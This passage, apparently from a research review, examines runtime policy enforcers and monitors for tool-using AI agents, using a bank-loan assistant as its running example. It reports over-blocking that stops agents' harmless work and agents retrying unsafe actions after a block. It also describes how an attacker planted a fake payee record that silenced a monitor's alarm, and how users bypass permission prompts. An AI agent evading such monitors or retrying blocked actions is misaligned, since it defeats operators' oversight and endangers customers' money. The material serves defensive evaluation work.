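They also tried ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks with an unsafe side effect. A model first read each task description and wrote rules for that task. ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 unsafe runs, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. Writing rules after seeing the task is much easier than writing them in advance for whatever a user might ask. The results from commercial agents thus carry over in part, since the same kinds of check work but the rule set needs continued updating.

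### Cases nobody foresaw

Suppose the lender's bank adds a function to its payment tool for changing the account a loan is paid into. The assistant receives a forged letter in Ana's name, changes her account and sends $9,000 to a fraudster. The consent rule and the approval-gap rule don't apply, and the payment is below the $10,000 limit, so the assistant has broken no rule.

People can't tell what a rule set is missing by examining the rules alone. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes an enforcer for tool calls, warns that having executable rules doesn't prove that a policy is complete, and recommends testing the rules on scenarios written independently by other people.

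In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) show how much missing rules can lower a measured violation rate. Their compiler turns a written policy into checks on tool calls, and they measured the remaining violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules. On a retail policy, they first found that 3.3% of the agent's changes to the database broke a rule. An audit then showed that the hand-written set didn't properly cover two clauses, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for an identical one. Adding both raised the figure to 6.9% for the same recorded actions. Both clauses were in the written policy, so an auditor could find the gaps by comparing it with the hand-written rules. That comparison can't reveal a danger that nobody imagined when writing the policy.

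A systematic search for hazards helps, but it produces more requirements than anyone can use. For the medical policy, Hong and colleagues ran an automated hazard analysis of an assistant with eight tools. It proposed 5,138 requirements, which they sampled and merged down to 38. Many of the 5,138 surely overlap, but the 38 still leave out most of what the analysis found, and the analysis may have missed hazards.

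### Words without a sharp boundary

Some gaps remain even when the rule's author has thought of the case. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists toy cars, bicycles and war-memorial tanks as doubtful. Hart called the clear cases the core of settled meaning and the doubtful ones the penumbra. He borrowed the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term "open texture" for this feature of language. Learning more about bicycles wouldn't settle whether the rule covers them, so somebody has to decide.

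Legislators often leave terms open to interpretation on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that terms such as "reasonable" and "fair" let courts judge case by case, so a programmer who replaces them with numbers changes the rule. Suppose the lender may phone late payers only at reasonable hours and codes this as 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. The enforcer then allows a noon call to a nurse who works nights and blocks a 9 p.m. call that the customer asked for.

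Letting a language model interpret the word preserves the flexibility, but the answer may depend on the model. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They asked five other models, now old, whether the replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the five models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree in over 85%.

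To measure the size of the disagreement, He and colleagues use entropy,

$$H=-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the share of models that give the verdict $y$. With a yes-or-no verdict, $H$ is 0 if all five models agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, entropy usually fell when the models received an instruction on how to interpret the rule, such as to read it narrowly or to follow its purpose. The best instruction differed from rule to rule.

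Models can agree on a verdict and still be wrong. If the lender tells every model to interpret "marketing" narrowly, they may all classify a loan email that ends with a credit-card offer as not marketing. Without such an instruction, replacing the model can change what the consent rule forbids, even though the rule's text stays the same.

### Harm that never passes the enforcer

An enforcer that checks only tool calls can't stop an agent from doing harm with words alone. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. The lender could face a similar claim if its assistant wrongly told Ana that she could repay her loan early without a fee.

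Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from NOMOS. The rules that Mondl and colleagues translated can't block anything that happens only in conversation, and the guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* covers only actions that pass through the enforcer. In the 28 unsafe runs that ActPlane failed to stop, the harm was in a message, in the contents of a file, or in a change inside another service that ActPlane doesn't observe.

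Developers can also send every reply through the enforcer, but judging free text usually requires a learned model. They can avoid this by using fixed replies where the wording matters most. For example, after each loan decision, the lender's software could show the customer the repayment terms from the contract, regardless of what the assistant has written.

Omissions are harder still. If the assistant never mentions that Ana qualifies for a cheaper loan, the enforcer has no action to block. It can help only if somebody has written a rule that requires the assistant to disclose this information.

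### Allow or deny by default

The enforcer needs a default for requests that no rule covers. If it allows them by default, the assistant can change Ana's account because of a forged letter. Denying anything the rules don't explicitly permit prevents this fraud, but also blocks the change for every customer who really has switched banks.

Suppose 300 of the assistant's requests each month are of a kind that no rule covers, and 6 of them (2%) are harmful. Default allow lets 6 harmful actions through, while default deny blocks 294 useful ones. If $p$ is the harmful share, $H$ the cost of a harmful action and $B$ the cost of blocking a useful one, denying is cheaper when

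$$pH>(1-p)B.$$

If 2% of the actions that no rule covers are harmful, denying them by default is worthwhile only when a harmful action does more than 49 times as much damage as a needless block. A loan paid to a fraudster easily meets that condition, but a badly worded note in an internal file doesn't. The lender could therefore deny by default for payments, account changes and outside messages, and allow by default for internal notes that staff can correct.

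In NOMOS's tests on AgentDojo, the drawbacks of denying actions depended heavily on the job. Yu and colleagues wrote a policy for each of the benchmark's four settings. The main rules let the agent act only on recipients and other targets the user had named, with an exception for known payees in banking.

| Setting | Harmless tasks completed without NOMOS | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
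| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 90.5% | 14.3% |

People who ask an agent to pay a bill often name the payee. In team messaging, a typical request is to summarise an article a colleague posted and send the summary to the team, so the agent has to get the article's address from the colleague's message. The rule can't distinguish that address from one planted by an attacker. It cut the attack success rate in team messaging from 70.5% to zero, but it left the assistant nearly useless.

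The same choice arises within a single rule, which can be written as a ban or as a condition for permission. As in the Cedar example, if the fact the rule depends on is missing, a ban lets the payment through, while a condition for permission blocks it. Yu and colleagues' compiler favors conditions for permission in rules about confirmation and authorization.

### People and learned guards for the remainder

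The lender could have each of the 300 requests judged individually, either by a loan officer, who would make about 14 decisions per working day, or by a learned guard. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent give a rough idea of how each option might perform. People turned down 3% of ordinary prompts and 13.6% of dangerous ones, while the two-stage guard blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of unwanted ones.

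| Treatment of the 300 requests | Harmful actions that go through | Useful actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 6 | 0 |
| Deny all | 0 | 294 |
| Ask a person | About 5 | Up to 9 |
| Ask a learned guard | About 1 | About 1 |

The guard looks best here, but Anthropic built it for coding, and nobody has measured how well it would judge cases a bank didn't foresee. Loan officers may do much better than the testers if they see only 14 requests a day and must phone the customer before approving an account change.

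A learned guard also has a default for when it is unsure. JevAct, the decision gate from *Think Before You Act*, lets doubtful cases pass. Its developers also dropped 17 questions about the airline policy because the model confidently reported violations on more than 10% of the calls to a tool. This avoids needless objections, but the guard no longer checks those points. For a payment, the lender should reverse the default and send the request to an officer unless the model is confident that the customer asked for it.

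Decisions by people can also shrink the remainder over time. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes Hart's theory that past decisions gradually give a vague rule its content, because later decisions tend to follow them. The lender's officers could likewise record why they approved or refused each request. If they keep approving account changes only after calling the customer, the lender can write an exact rule that permits a change once the records show a call to the phone number on file. The enforcer can then handle those requests, which leaves the officers more time for new kinds of request.

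## Why do sound rules misfire in use?

A rule can state exactly what its author meant, cover the case at hand, and still block the wrong action or let the wrong one through. The problem is usually the facts the enforcer feeds into it.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Say the lender's assistant takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are violations. A detector catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It raises 9.5 true alarms on average (95% of 10) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so only one alarm in twelve is real. In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are violations, $d$ the share of violations that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

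$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

With these numbers the share is 8.7%. Catching every violation would raise it only to 9.1%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

The same arithmetic applies to any rule that depends on a sensor reading or a classifier's label, such as "this email is marketing". Rules about the past can also preserve an error. Suppose a classifier searches customers' messages for withdrawals of consent and wrongly detects a withdrawal in 1% of messages. After each customer has sent 30 messages, 26% of customers have at least one false withdrawal on record, and the consent formula blocks marketing to them until they consent again.

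Real detectors often do worse than 1%. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests learned guards for agents that act in physical surroundings, such as robots. One guard raised a false alarm on 26.8% of safe tasks when it checked the agent's plan as text. Adding the camera image lowered this to 18.1% but also let more attacks through. The care robot, which scored perfectly on 750 test cases, avoided such errors because a test program stood in for its camera. In *StepGuard* (2026), 43.6% of a learned guard's 307 false alarms came from harmless uses of sensitive tools. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports a much lower rate of four false alarms in 250 harmless runs. Cautious wording, such as a plan to "verify user permission before proceeding", triggered all four.

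One remedy is to let the enforcer send uncertain cases to a slower check or to a person, instead of always choosing between "allow" and "block". If violations were as rare as in the example above, the fast first stage of Anthropic's guard for coding agents would raise about 850 false alarms and catch 9 violations. Adding the second stage would cut the false alarms to about 40 but miss one more violation. *Parallax* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Its strictest setting blocked 18 of 50 ordinary development actions. When the enforcer sent the types of action that its classifier often misjudged to a second check, it blocked none of the 50, although with so few actions the true rate of false blocks could still be about 6%.

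The comparison of harms for requests that no rule covers also applies to alarms. If 8.7% of alarms are real, blocking every flagged action prevents more damage than it causes only if a violation is more than about ten times as damaging as a needless block.

### Rules without the records they need

Many rules require an approval, and the enforcer has to find that approval in the trace. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined whether existing recordings contain enough information for such rules. They used AgentDojo and STAC, a benchmark whose attacks consist of steps that look harmless one by one. They replayed the recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, without running any agent. Each of their five general rules required an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such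 as deleting something, paying or sending data outside. The rule for deletions was:

$$\square\,\forall a.\;\big(\text{destructive}(a)\rightarrow\blacklozenge\,\text{approved}(a)\big)$$

At least one rule fired on 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%) and on 70.1% of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. The rules also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, only about one alarm in 420 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions.

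The fault lay in the benchmarks' traces, not in the logic. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so the condition "approved earlier" is always false and the payment rule forbids every payment. A list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts. STAC's users send more messages, but they grant permission before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 cases. Neither benchmark records when events happen, so no monitor can check a condition such as "within 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the value of a temporal rule depends as much on what the trace records as on what the logic can express.

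The gap is avoidable. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the policy requires agents to ask customers' permission before changing anything, and the customer gives permission before a change in 52.5% of the recorded runs. But these runs include no attacks, so they can't show how many the rules would catch.

A more specific rule raised fewer false alarms where AgentDojo recorded some relevant history. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that fires only if the payee never appeared in earlier account data. The share of harmless runs with an alarm fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but the new rule also removed 75 false alarms in 700 harmless banking runs by various models.

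But an attacker can exploit that history. Adding one line that listed the attacker's account as an earlier payee stopped the alarm in 94% of the flagged banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and neither detection nor false alarms changed. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still evade the rule.

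Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including its time, the recipient, the identifier of any approval, and the state before and after. They have not tested the full set. For approvals alone, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) provides some evidence that better records help. Its method ties each approval to the exact effect of an action. Agents using it completed all 97 of AgentDojo's harmless tasks without a false block, with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. The approvers were simulated. When an attacker flooded them with requests, 45% to 60% of attacks succeeded even with a limit on requests.

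An enforcer also needs a safe default for when a record is missing. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents an enforcer that distinguishes a missing fact from a false one and refuses the action in either case. That avoids the error in the Cedar example, where a missing field let a payment through, but it blocks legitimate work when nobody supplies the evidence. In one test, where agents had permission to read records but not to change them, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the completion of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

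### Changing data, tools and populations

A fact can be correct when the enforcer checks it but wrong by the time the action takes effect. Suppose a loan officer approves payment 881, and the file changes just before the money goes out. The payment is still fine if a colleague has added a note, but not if the officer has withdrawn the approval.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026; a different team from ActPlane's) tested three ways to handle such changes, using 16 kinds of operation on a real database. They introduced changes in the gap between reading a record and acting on it.

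| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block |
|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% |
| This record has changed | 80% |
| A condition for the action no longer holds | 0% |

None of the three checks allowed an unsafe action in the cases their conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues then added five dangers that the conditions did not cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The precise check missed all five, while the two cruder ones stopped three. A precise check is therefore better only if its list of conditions is nearly complete.

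The agent's confidence could not replace checking. The models gave 87% of their proposed actions the highest of ten confidence levels, and these ratings barely distinguished safe actions from unsafe ones. This is unsurprising, since the change wasn't visible to the models.

Tools change more slowly than data, but renaming one can disable a rule. If the bank replaces `SendPayment` with `TransferFunds`, a ban that mentions only the old name no longer stops anything. If the enforcer denies unknown tools by default, it blocks all payments instead. In a study by Kekatos and colleagues, the software first misclassified some Slack tools as approvals because "Slack" contains "ack", short for "acknowledge". The researchers later tried different tables for assigning tools to types of action, using the same rules and recorded runs. Depending on the table, the rules fired on 26% to 44% of harmless AgentDojo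 runs. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), a simple lookup of tool names separated safe from unsafe actions well in familiar settings but failed in a new one.

Whole rule sets can have the same problem. With ActGov's rules for AgentDojo, an agent completed only 10% of tasks on the AgentDyn benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues tested the reverse, the agent completed 22.4% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo with rules from AgentDyn, compared with 75.5% with rules developed on AgentDojo. No attacks succeeded in either direction, so a company that tracked only security would not notice the problem.

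Thresholds and detectors can become less useful even if nobody changes the software. At 3% inflation, $10,000 buys about a quarter less after ten years, so the lender's payment rule would send more ordinary payments to an officer. As the assistant improves, a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. If violations in the earlier example fall from 10 to 1 in 10,000 actions, the detector still raises about 100 false alarms for roughly one real violation. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the experiments above compare different settings instead of following one rule set for years.

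The remedy is to retest the rules whenever a tool, a data source or the agent changes. Each rule needs at least one test action that it should allow and one that it should block, because a high block rate alone proves little, as the MedAgentBench replay showed. There is some evidence that revising rules works. Zheng and colleagues, who developed ActPlane, showed a language model the violations that its rules had missed and let it revise each rule once. Detection rose from 77% to 95%. But they reran only the missed cases, so the revised rules may also block more harmless actions.

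### Labels that spread to everything

Influence tracking has its own fault, which security researchers call label creep. In the earlier example, it put 40 applicants' tags on a single marketing email. Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls, and 4 of them, at random points, read sensitive data. On average, the first of these is about the fourth call. If a single agent does all the work and keeps the sensitive label after that call, about 17 of the 20 calls (84%) get the label. If a separate agent makes the four sensitive calls and passes nothing on, only those four get it.

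Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulation to test how far such divisions of labour can help. They spread random tasks over groups of 5 to 20 agents and counted the calls that ran under a sensitive label. The count fell when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. But direct links take a lot of work to monitor, since 5 agents have 10 possible links between them and 20 agents have 190. Even the ideal arrangement of links did not stop the labels from spreading. The simulation contained no language model and did not measure whether tasks succeeded, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

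Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. FlowSeal uses a separate checking model for this, though that model can make mistakes. Another option is to track individual pieces of data instead of labelling the agent's whole context. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this reduces needless labelling but slows the agent down considerably.

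### Over-blocking on ordinary tasks

Enforcers without broad labels also block too much. Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with several other defences, including Progent and CaMeL, which separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. *AgentGuard* (2026) measured how learned guardrails affected a coding agent.

| Enforcer | Setting | Harmless work completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
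| Progent | AgentDojo | 87.8% | 81.6% |
| Progent | AgentDyn | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 87.8% | 20.4% |
| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 76.7% | 0% |
| AgentGuard | Coding | 49.0% | 42.0% |

The first four rows come from the developers of a competing system, who had to adapt CaMeL for the test, so a better set-up might lose less. Even so, the gap between the two benchmarks is large. AgentDyn's tasks often require an agent to act on something it learns along the way, and attacks rely on the same behaviour. AgentGuard had a better trade-off, cutting the number of tasks with abnormal behaviour from 74 to 36 in 100.

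People who face too many interruptions find ways around them. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to allow any Python program. Those who keep the prompts pay less attention over time. In Anthropic's study, paid testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

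*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Incident reports can identify cases where automatic approval led to harm, but they can't show how often it does. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. This evidence concerns requests for approval. People would probably also switch off an enforcer that keeps blocking their work, but neither study measured that.

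### Explaining a block to the agent

A false block does less damage if the agent can recover from it. Anthropic's guard returns a refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to proceed. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the guard stops the agent and prompts the user. Hong and colleagues' guardrails returned an error message, and the in-car assistant succeeded more often with the guardrails than without them.

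The information an enforcer gives an agent affects how often the agent retries an unsafe action. In the database tests by Zheng, Long and colleagues, agents whose action had become unsafe tried it again 48.2% of the time when told only that the record's version had changed. Giving them the current data reduced this to 26.6%. Also telling them that a condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%. The enforcer would have blocked these attempts anyway, so the more detailed messages reduced wasted effort but did not add protection.

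ActPlane's tests showed a similar effect. Agents corrected themselves after 97.7% of detected violations when ActPlane explained the block, and after 31.4% when it gave only a generic error. But with explanations, wrong interventions also rose from 1 to 18 in 76 compliant runs. A plausible reason is that agents obey a refusal they understand, even when the rule is wrong.

In LeanGuard's tests on τ²-bench, explanations helped less. Agents met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of refused cases when the refusal was explained, compared with 5.5% when it wasn't. Task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. Many refused actions can't be repaired, because the policy forbids them whatever the agent does.

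Where a repair is possible, the enforcer could suggest it. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change that would get a refused call allowed, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found one, typically within 2 milliseconds, for 88 of 252 calls that LeanGuard had refused because of a wrong detail. They ran the search only on recorded refusals, so no agent received the suggestions. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the same change by itself. It completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, but in only 7 of the other 66. The suggestions therefore look useful, although an agent that finds the right correction alone may also be better at the rest of the task.
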